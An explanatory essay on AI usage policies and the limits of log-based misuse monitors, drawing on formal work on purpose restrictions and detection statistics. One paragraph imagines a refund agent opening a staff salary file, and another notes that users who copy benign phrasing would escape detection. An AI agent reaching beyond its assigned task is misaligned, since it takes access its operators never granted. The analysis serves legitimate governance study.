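# Purpose-based usage restrictions and what a monitor can observe in prompts and outputs

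## What usage restrictions say and what a monitor sees

AI developers publish rules about what people may use their models for. Some rules concern the text that goes into or comes out of a model, such as a ban on sexually explicit stories. Many others concern a purpose, a kind of user or a later use. A *purpose restriction* is a rule that can allow or ban the same action depending on what it is for, such as "not for medical diagnosis." To enforce their rules, developers run a *monitor*, software that reads a model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks some of them.

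Suppose three people send a chatbot the same message, asking what could make a 54-year-old woman's left arm suddenly go numb. One is the woman herself, who is worried. Another is a nursing student revising for an exam, and the third is a novelist writing a scene in which a character collapses. A usage restriction that says "not for medical diagnosis" applies only to the woman, but a monitor that received only the three identical messages could not tell the senders apart.

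### Cards, policies and licences

A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and intended uses. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a format of one or two pages, with fields for the primary intended uses, the primary intended users and the out-of-scope uses. They based the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys. In their first examples, a text classifier's card might carry the note "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an image model's card might limit it to black-and-white pictures. Software can enforce both limits by inspecting the input.

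The sample cards in the same paper went further. The card for a classifier that scores comments for toxicity includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation." Neither a comment nor its score shows whether a human moderator reviews the comment before the site removes it. The card for a smile detector excludes emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photographs relied on physical appearance. But the detector produces the same output whether someone is sorting holiday photos or trying to judge the mood of job applicants.

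An *out-of-scope statement* is a sentence in a model's documentation that names a use the model is not meant or not allowed for. Such statements began mostly as warnings that the model might not work, but later model cards mix the warning with prohibition. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports that developers wrote them either because they had not designed the model for the situation or because they thought the stakes were too high. The card for Falcon-180B, a large model from the United Arab Emirates, lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", so whether a use is out of scope depends on assessment records that someone else holds. A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) asks for uses the model is not designed for, "including potential misuse cases".

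A *usage policy*, also called an acceptable use policy, has legal force because developers write it into their terms of service or a licence, whereas model cards "are not enforceable contracts" (Klyman, 2024). Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. In April 2024, Anthropic prohibited 69 categories of use, while the business-software company Writer prohibited 14. Of the 30 policies, 26 restricted disinformation and 8 restricted medical advice.

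A *licence* grants the right to use, copy and change the model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on the sharing platform Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2%, and a usage policy in only 21.2%. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented their models.

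The 21.2% does not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Their choice seems right for rules meant to bind people, since someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that the policy exists. Restrictions can also conflict with a model's licence. Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights with no conditions on use, cover 61.4% of the models. A developer who adds a list of forbidden purposes to such a licence may already have granted permission for them.

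When a company keeps a model on its own servers, its usage policy sets the restrictions on how people may use the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy archive ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including individuals, customers of cloud providers, *deployers* (businesses that build products on someone else's model) and the people who use those products.

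### What the monitor reads, and who runs it

A monitor works from a *log*, the record of what passed through the model and of the account it passed through. At its fullest the log has five parts:

- the prompt, meaning whatever the user typed or uploaded;
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer places ahead of the conversation;
- the output;
- tool calls, the requests a model sends to other software, for instance to search the web or run a command;
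- account history, such as earlier traffic, past flags and billing details.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company monitors Claude for misuse. Several classifiers run at once on live conversations, each checking for one type of violation. Another system summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, looks harmless one message at a time. Investigators also watch social media and hacker forums and compare what they find with the company's own records. A monitor that reads only the log does not have this outside material.

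A flag from these monitoring systems does not establish that a user broke the policy. Anthropic also runs safeguards that block certain outputs in real time, and it tells users that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". The safeguards respond to text, but whether someone broke the policy can depend on much more than the text.

The customer's contract determines how much is logged and who may read it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers approved for "zero data retention" keep their content out of those logs and, in exchange, take responsibility for their own users' compliance with the rules. A few checks still apply to these customers. For example, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and retains suspected matches for human review.

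When a developer's model is sold through a cloud host, the company that wrote the usage restriction may not be the one that reads the log. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported on a dispute over Anthropic's access to data from Bedrock customers who used its model Claude Fable 5. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the arrangement destroyed Bedrock's value as neutral ground between companies and model providers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Its own staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it shares none of the retained traffic with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* says that the setting that once allowed sharing with the developer survives as a legacy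 option. It still gives customers access to Fable 5, but AWS now handles it like the setting that permits review by its own staff, and sends nothing to Anthropic. For an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing whatever the customer chooses, so identical requests to the two models can leave different records.

A deployer may know more than either of them, because it has its own login records and knows which page a user was on when they asked the question. A developer has no log when other people run its open weights, because the prompts go to whoever controls the machine.

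Outsiders see the least of how models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though many of the indicators had changed. Usage after release was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, so outsiders have little evidence to check a developer's account of how well it enforces a rule.

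### Six kinds of restriction

The clauses in these policies differ in the kind of fact that determines whether someone has broken them, though they are written as similar bullet points.

| The verdict depends on | A current clause | What one would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Anthropic: "Depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts" | What the text describes |
| Purpose | Anthropic: "Analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization" | Why someone wants the posts sorted |
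| The user | Anthropic: no access for "a person or entity that was previously banned" | Who is at the keyboard |
| A third party's permission | OpenAI: no "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" | Whether the people pictured agreed |
| Downstream use | OpenAI: no outputs "later used or supplied for those training purposes" | Where the output went |
| Human review | OpenAI: no "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Whether a person checked before anything happened |

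Content clauses come closest to the 100-token rule in the first model cards, but checking them takes more than spotting a forbidden word. Klyman observes that these bans generally cover requests to generate the material, while a model will still classify a toxic comment that someone pastes in. A monitor can tell these cases apart from the log alone, because it contains both the request and the response.

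*Downstream use* means what someone does with an output after the model produces it. The training clause in the table forbids using OpenAI's outputs to help build a rival model, including outputs from ordinary product use. A conversation that breaks no rule when it takes place can therefore become part of a breach months later, even though its text is the same. Permission clauses also depend on facts that prompts and outputs may not show. A photograph contains no record of consent, and a vulnerability scan looks the same whether or not the system's owner agreed to it.

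Many clauses combine several of these facts. Anthropic forbids tools that infer people's emotions "except for medical or safety reasons", and OpenAI has a similar exception in its rule for workplaces and schools. A monitor could reliably recognise emotion inference and still be unable to determine whether the exception applies. Anthropic's rule against impersonation exempts parody if it is clearly disclosed, but the disclosure may happen only when somebody posts the result. In such clauses, a monitor can identify possible violations, but whether they are actual violations still depends on facts it can't observe.

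### Whose purpose

"Purpose" can refer to the aims of three different parties. The provider's intended purpose is what the developer offers the model for, and the developer can write it down. The deployer's purpose is what its product is for. The end user's purpose is what the person typing wants from the answer. These purposes can easily differ within a single request. For example, a nurse whose own arm has gone numb might type the numb-arm question into an exam-preparation app. The developer offers a general-purpose model, the deployer teaches nursing, and the user wants a diagnosis.

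OpenAI has moved one of its rules from users to deployers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier clause that barred users from using the service for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, that could cover a tenant who asked ChatGPT how to answer an eviction notice. The November 2026 version forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind. It covers a company that sells an eviction-advice bot with no lawyer involved, but not the tenant. The change probably also makes monitoring easier, because a deployer tends to describe its product in a system prompt that is reused across thousands of conversations, whereas a tenant has no reason to explain anything.

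Until November 2022, OpenAI required deployers to register their applications. It then replaced this requirement with a mix of automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog under its policy. The 2026 revision provides for advance approval in particular cases, including law enforcement uses and services that give others direct access to its models. Applicants can state a purpose that their traffic would never reveal, though they can also state one purpose and pursue another.

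The end user's purpose is the hardest of these to determine. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". It gives the example of a question about the tactics of child predators, which could come from a malicious actor or a worried parent.

### The fixed-log test

A monitor can check some usage restrictions from the log alone, but others depend on facts outside it. If two situations could produce identical logs and only one would violate a restriction, the log is not enough to check that restriction.

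Let L(w) be the log that a situation w produces, and let V(w) be the correct verdict in that situation, breach or no breach. A monitor can always reach the correct verdict from the log only if V(w) = V(w′) for every pair of situations in which L(w) = L(w′). The patient's and the novelist's situations produce the same log but have different correct verdicts, so a monitor cannot always tell from the log whether the restriction was breached.

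A monitor can apply Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts from the text alone, because whether a story depicts a sex act doesn't depend on who asked for it or what they do with it. A monitor may misread a coy passage, but a better reader of the same text would correct the mistake. The text is not enough to apply the censorship clause, because a list of posts critical of a ministry could go to the ministry's censors or to a historian who documents censorship. Nor is it enough to apply the rule about banned people, since one of them could use a friend's laptop. The clauses on consent, training and human review have the same problem. For example, the log is the same whether or not the people in the photographs signed a consent form.

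Whether a monitor can determine that a rule was followed depends on what its log records. A bank whose software records each loan officer's sign-off may be able to check compliance with a human-review rule, while the model's developer, who sees only prompts and outputs, cannot. A log that cannot settle the question may still provide evidence. If most people who send a certain request have a forbidden purpose, the request is some evidence of that purpose, and a monitor can guess with some rate of error. It will still make the same guess about the patient and the novelist, because both sent the same text.

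## What a log can prove about purpose

Hospitals had this problem before AI developers did. Their computers record that a physician opened a patient's file, but not why. The US health privacy law HIPAA lets staff use patient information without the patient's authorization only for listed purposes, such as treatment and billing, so an auditor has to work out purposes from a record of actions. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) formally defines doing something "for" a purpose and derives from that definition what such an auditor can prove.

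They distinguished two kinds of rule. A *not-for rule* forbids one purpose and allows the rest. Yahoo, for instance, promised not to use the content of people's email for marketing. An *only-for rule* allows listed purposes and forbids all others, as when Bank of America let employees see customer information "for business purposes only". "Not for medical diagnosis" is a not-for rule. Anthropic's clause on inferring emotions works as an only-for rule, because it permits that activity only for medical and safety purposes. The kind of rule determines whether a log can prove a breach.

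### What it means to act for a purpose

On this account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed. A physician can order a test for diagnosis even if it turns out to be uninformative. A good result isn't enough either. A clerk who forwards a file only to save the hospital money is not forwarding it for treatment, even if the patient recovers as a result.

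Earlier researchers had mostly looked at results, counting an action as being for treatment if it furthered treatment. In their 2012 paper *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing checked which view matches ordinary usage. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them a hospital policy that let staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to provide treatment. A case worker shared a record in each of four short stories, which differed in the case worker's goal and in whether the specialist's treatment worked. After excluding 20 people who got basic facts about the stories wrong, they had 187 sets of answers.

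| The case worker's goal | Said the policy was obeyed when treatment worked | Said so when treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | 24% | 17% |

Changing the goal shifted the answers by more than 70 percentage points, while changing the outcome shifted them by at most 7. The researchers acknowledge that the stories described the case worker's plan explicitly, which may have prompted people to judge by it. One hospital scenario is also weak evidence for a general definition, though the margin is wide. Participants could apply the definition easily because they were given the goal in the questionnaire, but an auditor has only the record of what the case worker did.

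### Purpose as a reward

To get from actions back to plans, the auditor calculates what someone planning for the purpose would have done. Tschantz and colleagues do this with a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of making choices one after another when chance affects the results. It lists:

- the states that a situation can be in;
- the actions available;
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
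- a reward for taking each action in each state.

The purpose determines the rewards. Actions earn points for helping the patient if the purpose is treatment, or for winning customers if it is marketing. Using points instead of a single goal to reach suits purposes like marketing, which are never complete.

A plan picks an action for every state. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward,

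E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with 0 < γ < 1,

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ makes a reward worth less the later it comes, so a plan that reaches the same result with a needless delay scores lower.

Discounting does not remove every pointless action. Once a patient has a diagnosis, sending the file to another clinic does not change the plan's total reward, so a plan that includes this step can still be optimal. But it would be odd to say that the physician sent the file for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop" and discard any optimal plan that merely adds steps to another optimal plan.

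Requiring every action to be necessary for the purpose would exclude too much. If a physician can reach a diagnosis through either an MRI scan or a specialist's opinion, neither is necessary, yet whichever one the physician chooses is for diagnosis. A weaker condition is that the action not be redundant. An action is redundant if the physician could drop it, keep everything else the same, and serve the purpose just as well.

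### The audit test

Suppose an auditor has a log ℓ and wants to know whether the actions in it could have been for a purpose p. The auditor builds two sets:

- B(ℓ) contains every sequence of events that could have produced the log. If the log is complete, there is only one. If it leaves things out, there may be many.
- O(p) contains every sequence of events that could result from an optimal plan for p with no redundant actions, however chance turns out.

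If the two sets share no members, nobody planning optimally for p would have left this log, so the auditor can conclude that the person was not planning for p. If the sets overlap, p remains possible but unproven, because the same sequence of actions may also belong to O(q) for some other purpose q.

In the main example in both papers, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that offers a new way of analyzing X-rays. He takes an X-ray of a patient and sends the medical record to his own practice. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment, but he also earns money from the referral.

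In the planning model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send it to his practice, where the test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12 and the other actions earn nothing. Someone who follows the best plan for treatment therefore reaches a diagnosis 98% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8).

Suppose the log records that the X-ray was clear and that the physician sent the record anyway. Diagnosing immediately would have earned 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step, which reduces its value to 12γ, or 10.8 if γ is 0.9. For any γ below 1, then, no optimal plan for treatment includes sending the record. The sets do not overlap, so the auditor has proved a breach of the only-for-treatment rule.

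Now suppose that the X-ray was unclear. Sending it gives a 0.8 chance of a diagnosis one step later. With the same γ, that is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 12 = 8.64, while stopping is worth nothing. A physician planning for treatment would send it, but so would one planning for profit, if each referral earns a reward of 9 and nothing else earns anything. The log is the same for both up to the moment of sending, so the profit-seeking physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

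They also say that exactly the same plan is optimal for both purposes, which doesn't follow from their numbers. A physician who cared only about profit would send the clear X-rays too, since sending one earns 9 and diagnosing straight away earns 0. This would expose his motive with about nine patients in ten. He would also have no reason to complete the diagnosis after the referral, so the log fits both purposes only if the audit stops when he sends the X-ray. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that this test can't detect a profit motive when the physician refers only patients whom a conscientious colleague would also refer.

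Tschantz and colleagues don't think this matters much, because a person who passes the test is at worst "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is reasonable for the hospital, where the patient with an unclear X-ray needed the referral anyway. It is much less reassuring when the harm comes after the recorded action. For example, a government censor could send a chatbot the same request as a historian, then use the answer to help remove people's posts.

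### Why the kind of rule matters

The test can prove only that the actions were not for p. That result means a breach under an only-for rule and compliance under a not-for rule.

| | Can a log prove a breach? | Can a log prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Only-for rule, such as "only for treatment" | Yes, if no plan for an allowed purpose could have produced it | Hardly ever, because a forbidden purpose usually fits as well |
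| Not-for rule, such as "not for profit" | No, because the person may have had some other purpose | Yes, if no plan for the forbidden purpose could have produced it |

Proving a purpose by elimination would require a complete list of the purposes a person might have. For this reason, Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance with an only-for rule "practically impossible" in realistic situations. The same difficulty protects someone who breaks a not-for rule, because the auditor has no proof as long as one innocent purpose fits the log, however suspicious the actions look.

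The test can therefore never prove that a chatbot user broke the rule "not for medical diagnosis", though it can clear users of breaking it. Asking a chatbot to convert a spreadsheet into another format is not part of any sensible plan for finding out what is wrong with your arm, and most requests to a general-purpose chatbot are probably as easy to clear. The question about the 54-year-old woman is harder to clear because a person seeking a diagnosis might send just that.

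An auditor can still decide which of the remaining cases to examine. Tschantz and colleagues suggest looking only at logs that fit the forbidden purpose and don't fit any allowed one. In the hospital, this would pick out only the clear X-rays. For a chatbot, it might pick out almost nothing, because studying and writing fiction are both allowed and together can explain nearly any medical question. To narrow the cases further, a monitor would have to estimate how likely each purpose is, instead of checking whether it is possible.

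A log gives an auditor more evidence under an only-for rule. Suppose a deployer uses the system prompt to instruct a model to rank salespeople by how cheerful they sound on calls. It is hard to think of a medical or safety purpose for this ranking, so the log comes close to proving a breach of Anthropic's emotion clause. If the only instruction is to estimate how tired each speaker sounds, the log is inconclusive, because a trucking company might want that estimate to prevent accidents or to decide whom to dismiss.

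Tschantz and colleagues wrote their test for audits after the fact, because later actions can reveal what an earlier one was for. As a complete log gets longer, the number of purposes that fit it can shrink but never grow, because if no plan for a purpose begins with the actions logged so far, no later action can make that purpose fit. A monitor that has to block or allow a request immediately therefore decides while the most purposes are still possible. It may block a user whose next few messages would have cleared them, or allow a request that turns out to fit no allowed purpose.

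An auditor who already knows someone's purpose can sometimes prove a breach of a not-for rule, if the rule restricts what information that person uses to pursue the purpose. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, gives the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network can show one of three advertisements. One earns 9 with women and 3 with men, another earns 3 with women and 9 with men, and the third earns 7 with everyone. A network that ignores gender and expects equal numbers of men and women would earn an average of 6 from either of the first two, so it should always show the third. If the log contains one of the other two, the network was not ignoring gender when it planned its marketing.

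This version of the test doesn't need to identify the purpose, because everyone agrees that showing advertisements is marketing, but it still can't reveal how the network made its choices. The paper distinguishes a "cognitive" definition of compliance, which requires the network to have ignored gender when choosing, from a "behaviorist" one, which requires only that its choices match those of a network that ignored gender. An auditor who sees only the choices can enforce only the behaviorist definition. A network would therefore pass even if it looked up a visitor's gender and considered it before showing the neutral advertisement.

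### Why chat logs prove less

The X-ray example works because the hospital's log records the deciding fact, whether the X-ray was clear. A chat log often lacks such a fact. The log of the numb-arm question doesn't record whether the woman exists or has already seen a doctor. B(ℓ) therefore includes the patient's situation, the student's and the novelist's, and overlaps with the plans for almost any purpose. The test's definition allows for incomplete logs, but the algorithm Tschantz and colleagues implemented handles only complete ones.

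The auditor also needs a planning model that includes what the person could have done but didn't. A hospital physician with an X-ray has fairly few options, but a chatbot user could phone a nurse, search the web, ask a friend or wait until morning, and the auditor would have to estimate how well each of these serves each purpose. Even small models can be slow to compute. In a different medical example, one audit took up to 27 seconds on a laptop when the model tracked a physician's last two actions, and up to 70 minutes when it tracked three. Faster computers would shorten the audit, but the auditor would still need the list of options and the probabilities.

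Even with a complete log and a good planning model, the test assumes that people plan optimally. They don't, and Tschantz and colleagues recognize that the test holds people to too high a standard. Under an only-for rule, it raises a false alarm when an honest but inefficient physician does something that no optimal plan for treatment contains. Under a not-for rule, it clears people who pursued the forbidden purpose badly.

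The second error is more serious for rules like "not for medical diagnosis", because the test can only clear people under such rules. The best plan for someone whose arm has suddenly gone numb is probably to go to an emergency department, where staff can examine her and run tests, not to type a question into a chatbot. An auditor who applied the test strictly would conclude that the worried woman was not seeking a diagnosis, although she was. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor also look more closely when actions do not fit an optimal plan for any allowed purpose but still advance the forbidden one to some degree. That would help only if her question did not fit the plans of students and novelists.

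People can also have several purposes, which are manageable when they arise one after another. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that it renames its games site for marketing reasons and then notifies its users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. They argue that the notice does not break the promise, because Yahoo sent it as a service to its users after deciding on the new name. By the same reasoning, if a clinic buys a chatbot to save money and a nurse then uses it to explain a prescription to a patient, the explanation is for the patient's care.

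Purposes are harder to assess when someone pursues several at once. In another of their examples, a man from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to give a lecture in Washington. Driving is cheaper, but he has time for both events only if he flies. The conference's auditor can say that he would have driven to Washington without the meeting. His employer's auditor can say that a flight to Washington doesn't help him get to New York. One possible rule is that an action is for every purpose without which the person would not have taken it. Each flight would then be for both events, and the conference would seem to owe him the flight to New York as well. Tschantz and colleagues find that counterintuitive and leave the problem unsolved.

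A usage policy that forbids a purpose raises the same question when a user has more than one. The nurse who types her own symptom into an exam-preparation app may want both to revise and to find out what is wrong with her. She has broken the rule "not for medical diagnosis" if it means that diagnosis must not be any part of her reason, but she might not have if it means only that diagnosis must not be the main reason. A developer could state in the policy which reading applies, but the nurse's log would look the same under either.

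The test should work better on some AI agents than on people chatting. A shop might give an agent six software tools to use only for processing refunds. The agent has no other way to act, and the log records every tool call and its result. If the agent opens the staff salary file, the auditor can check whether any plan for a refund would require that, much as with the clear X-ray. A failed check could still be a false alarm, since agents also make mistakes. It would also concern only the task the shop set, not what a customer intends to do with the refund.

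### Purposes attached to roles and workflows

Most earlier methods for enforcing purpose restrictions assigned purposes in advance, so they didn't have to infer them. Byun and colleagues, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, attached purposes to data and to job roles. The system gives people access when their role's purpose matches the data's, so a physician can open medical records but a marketing assistant can't. *PuRBAC*, a similar scheme, assigns permissions to roles according to purpose.

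These systems are easy to run because a computer only has to compare labels. But somebody must first decide which purposes belong to which role, and the method includes no procedure for doing so. It also can't distinguish between two uses of the same data by the same person. It would allow a physician to open a neighbor's file out of curiosity, because the role and the kind of data are both right. Tschantz and colleagues show that for the method to enforce a purpose restriction exactly, some fixed set of actions must be acceptable in any order and in any state. The X-ray rule doesn't meet this condition, because sending the record is acceptable after an unclear X-ray but not after a clear one. Some hospitals use broad role-based access anyway, so that nobody has to wait for permission in an emergency, and look for abuse afterwards.

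OpenAI's former requirement that deployers register their applications was similar to a role system because it attached a declared purpose to each application, which a monitor could then compare with the traffic. This comparison can expose a registered recipe app whose users mostly receive legal advice, but it does not reveal when some users of a registered nursing-exam app are asking about themselves.

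Other researchers, including Jafari and colleagues, attached purposes to *workflows*, the sequences of steps by which an organization gets something done. If a physician opens a record between admitting a patient and writing a prescription, the access belongs to the treatment workflow. This approach can account for the order of actions. *A Framework for Expressing and Enforcing Purpose-Based Privacy Policies* (2013) builds a formal logic on a similar idea and defines the purpose of an action by its place in a network of related actions. A 2013 thesis on the same problem, *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, criticizes the literature for treating purposes "mostly as opaque labels".

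Workflows are more precise than roles, but somebody still has to decide which workflows count as treatment. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues' approach left that decision to the auditor's intuition and seems to accept only workflows that actually advance the purpose. An honest but unsuccessful attempt at treatment might then count as a breach, contrary to what 95% of the survey participants said. In *Formalizing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, a poster summarizing their research, Tschantz, Datta and Wing write that past work presumes "an oracle" that supplies the labels. Their own method replaces that oracle with a planning model. Someone has to build the model too, but an auditor can dispute its probabilities and rewards one by one.

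In a Hippocratic database, everyone who requests data states a purpose. The software compares each request with earlier ones made for the same stated purpose and flags the request if it looks unusual. This method needs no theory of purpose and could run on chat traffic today, but it can flag an honest request that is unusual and miss a dishonest one that copies the usual pattern.

*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) still found the available proposals unsatisfactory, because their definitions of purpose were ambiguous or they gave too little support for enforcing policies while a system is running. It proposed a framework based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a different approach, in which an algorithm checks a log against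 a privacy policy and settles what it can, such as conditions about timing. The algorithm outputs whatever depends on purposes or beliefs as a "residual policy" that someone has to check by other means.

Organizations can also use a planning model in advance to write rules for staff. Tschantz and colleagues tried this for a regional exchange that stores many patients' medical records and allows physicians to read them only for treatment. They asked whether a physician with a free moment may read the record of someone who might become a patient later. The physician could instead study medical literature, which would help with every patient. If the chance that a particular person is the next patient is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that there is a next patient at all is 97%, reading that person's record would have to help them about 9,700 times as much as studying would to be the better use of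 time. Hardly any record could be that useful, so the exchange could tell physicians not to read a record unless they have reason to think the person is much more likely than average to come in. An auditor could check compliance partly from referrals and appointment lists.

In their 2011 paper, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the main use of purpose restrictions may be to guide the people who write an organization's more practical rules, which auditors then enforce. They expect that many hospitals would simply forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion first. Either rule would delay some patients, including the one in ten whose X-ray really was unclear. But the auditor would only have to check where the physician sent the record and whether a colleague had agreed, rather than work out why he sent it.

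## When two purposes produce the same request

A monitor that cannot prove someone's purpose can still estimate it. Tschantz and colleagues' audit test checks only whether a purpose is possible, so it gives the same result whether half of all patients would send a message or only one in a million would. An estimate uses that difference, but it will sometimes be wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of forbidden cases that a monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of permitted cases that it flags by mistake. A monitor needs a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, and the texts limit how far apart the two rates can be.

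### The best any monitor can do

Suppose that everyone with a question about a numb arm sends one of three messages, in these invented proportions:

| Message | Patients | Students and novelists |
|---|---|---|
| "What could make a 54-year-old woman's left arm suddenly go numb?" | 50% | 50% |
| "My left arm has suddenly gone numb. What's wrong with me?" | 45% | 10% |
| "Which answer is right in this exam question about a numb arm?" | 5% | 40% |

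To enforce the rule "not for medical diagnosis", a monitor could flag only the message about "my left arm". It would detect 45% of the patients and falsely flag 10% of the others, including some novelists who write "my" because their character is speaking. If it also flagged the question about the 54-year-old woman, it would detect 95% of the patients and falsely flag 60% of the others. The difference between the detection rate and the false-flag rate is 35 percentage points in both cases, and no other choice of messages makes it larger.

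The same reasoning works for any number of possible texts. Let P(x) be the share of people with the forbidden purpose who send the text x, and let Q(x) be the share of people with permitted purposes who send it. If a monitor flags every text in some set A, its detection rate D is the sum of P(x) over A, and its false alarm rate F is the sum of Q(x) over A. Therefore

D − F = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], summed over the texts in A.

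This sum is largest when A contains exactly the texts that people with the forbidden purpose send more often, those with P(x) > Q(x). Any other text adds zero or a negative number. Statisticians call the largest possible value the *total variation distance* between P and Q:

D − F ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all texts.

The ½ is there because P and Q each add up to 1, so the texts where P is larger and the texts where Q is larger contribute equal amounts to the sum. In the table, the differences are 0, 35 and 35 points, and half their total is 35. A monitor that flags some texts at random does no better, because its two rates are averages of the rates of monitors that don't use randomness.

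If both groups send the same texts in the same proportions, the distance is zero and D equals F. To catch 80% of the people with the forbidden purpose, the monitor must then also flag 80% of everyone else. A more capable monitor would not help, because the limit already assumes the best possible choice of A.

If the monitor also reads account history or the deployer's system prompt, x stands for that whole record. This might help, because two people who sent the same message may have different records. Summarizing the record can't increase the distance, because the monitor can no longer distinguish two records that have the same summary. When Anthropic analyzes summaries of many conversations together, any gain comes from combining the conversations.

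For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues wrote 45 neutral queries and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive, so that the same wording could serve either purpose. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want material to turn against a group of people. The researchers kept a query only if at least five of six annotators agreed on which motive was which. The annotators had little trouble telling the motives apart when they were written out, but the query alone doesn't show which one the user has.

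The distance also depends on how people behave, so it can change after monitoring begins. The patients in the table can be detected because many write "my". If they learned to send the same mix of messages as students and novelists, the distance would fall to zero even though their purpose hadn't changed.

### Rare purposes and false alarms

Most flags can be wrong even when the two purposes produce very different texts, because the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are forbidden, can be low. Suppose 1 sender in 1,000 has the forbidden purpose, and a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These rates are good, since they are possible only if the total variation distance between the texts is at least 0.75.

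Among 100,000 senders, 100 have the forbidden purpose, and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. Of the 5,075 flags, 80 are correct, about 1.6%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one permitted sender in 1,250.

The flag still raises the probability of a forbidden purpose from 0.1% to 1.6%, which may be enough to decide which conversations a person should review. But a company that suspended every flagged account would suspend about 62 innocent people for each guilty one.

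Anthropic takes this risk into account. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* a system that summarizes conversations with the company's model Claude and groups similar ones so that staff can look for patterns of misuse. They warn that automatic bans based on these groups could affect people who had broken no rule, and they report that Anthropic takes no automated enforcement action based on the groups alone.

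They also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's other safety classifiers. Those classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because résumés contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. In both cases they misread the text, whereas the total variation limit concerns the errors that remain even when a monitor interprets the text correctly.

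### Evidence from several requests

A monitor can improve its estimate by reading more of what a person sends. The calculation is easiest with odds, where a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 to 999. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely that evidence is under the forbidden purpose than under a permitted one.

Suppose someone sends ten independent requests, each twice as likely under the forbidden purpose. The odds become

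(1/999) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/999,

which is a probability of about 51%. None of the ten requests would justify much suspicion alone. If each request were equally likely under both purposes, however, every likelihood ratio would be 1, and a thousand such requests would leave the probability at 1 in 1,000.

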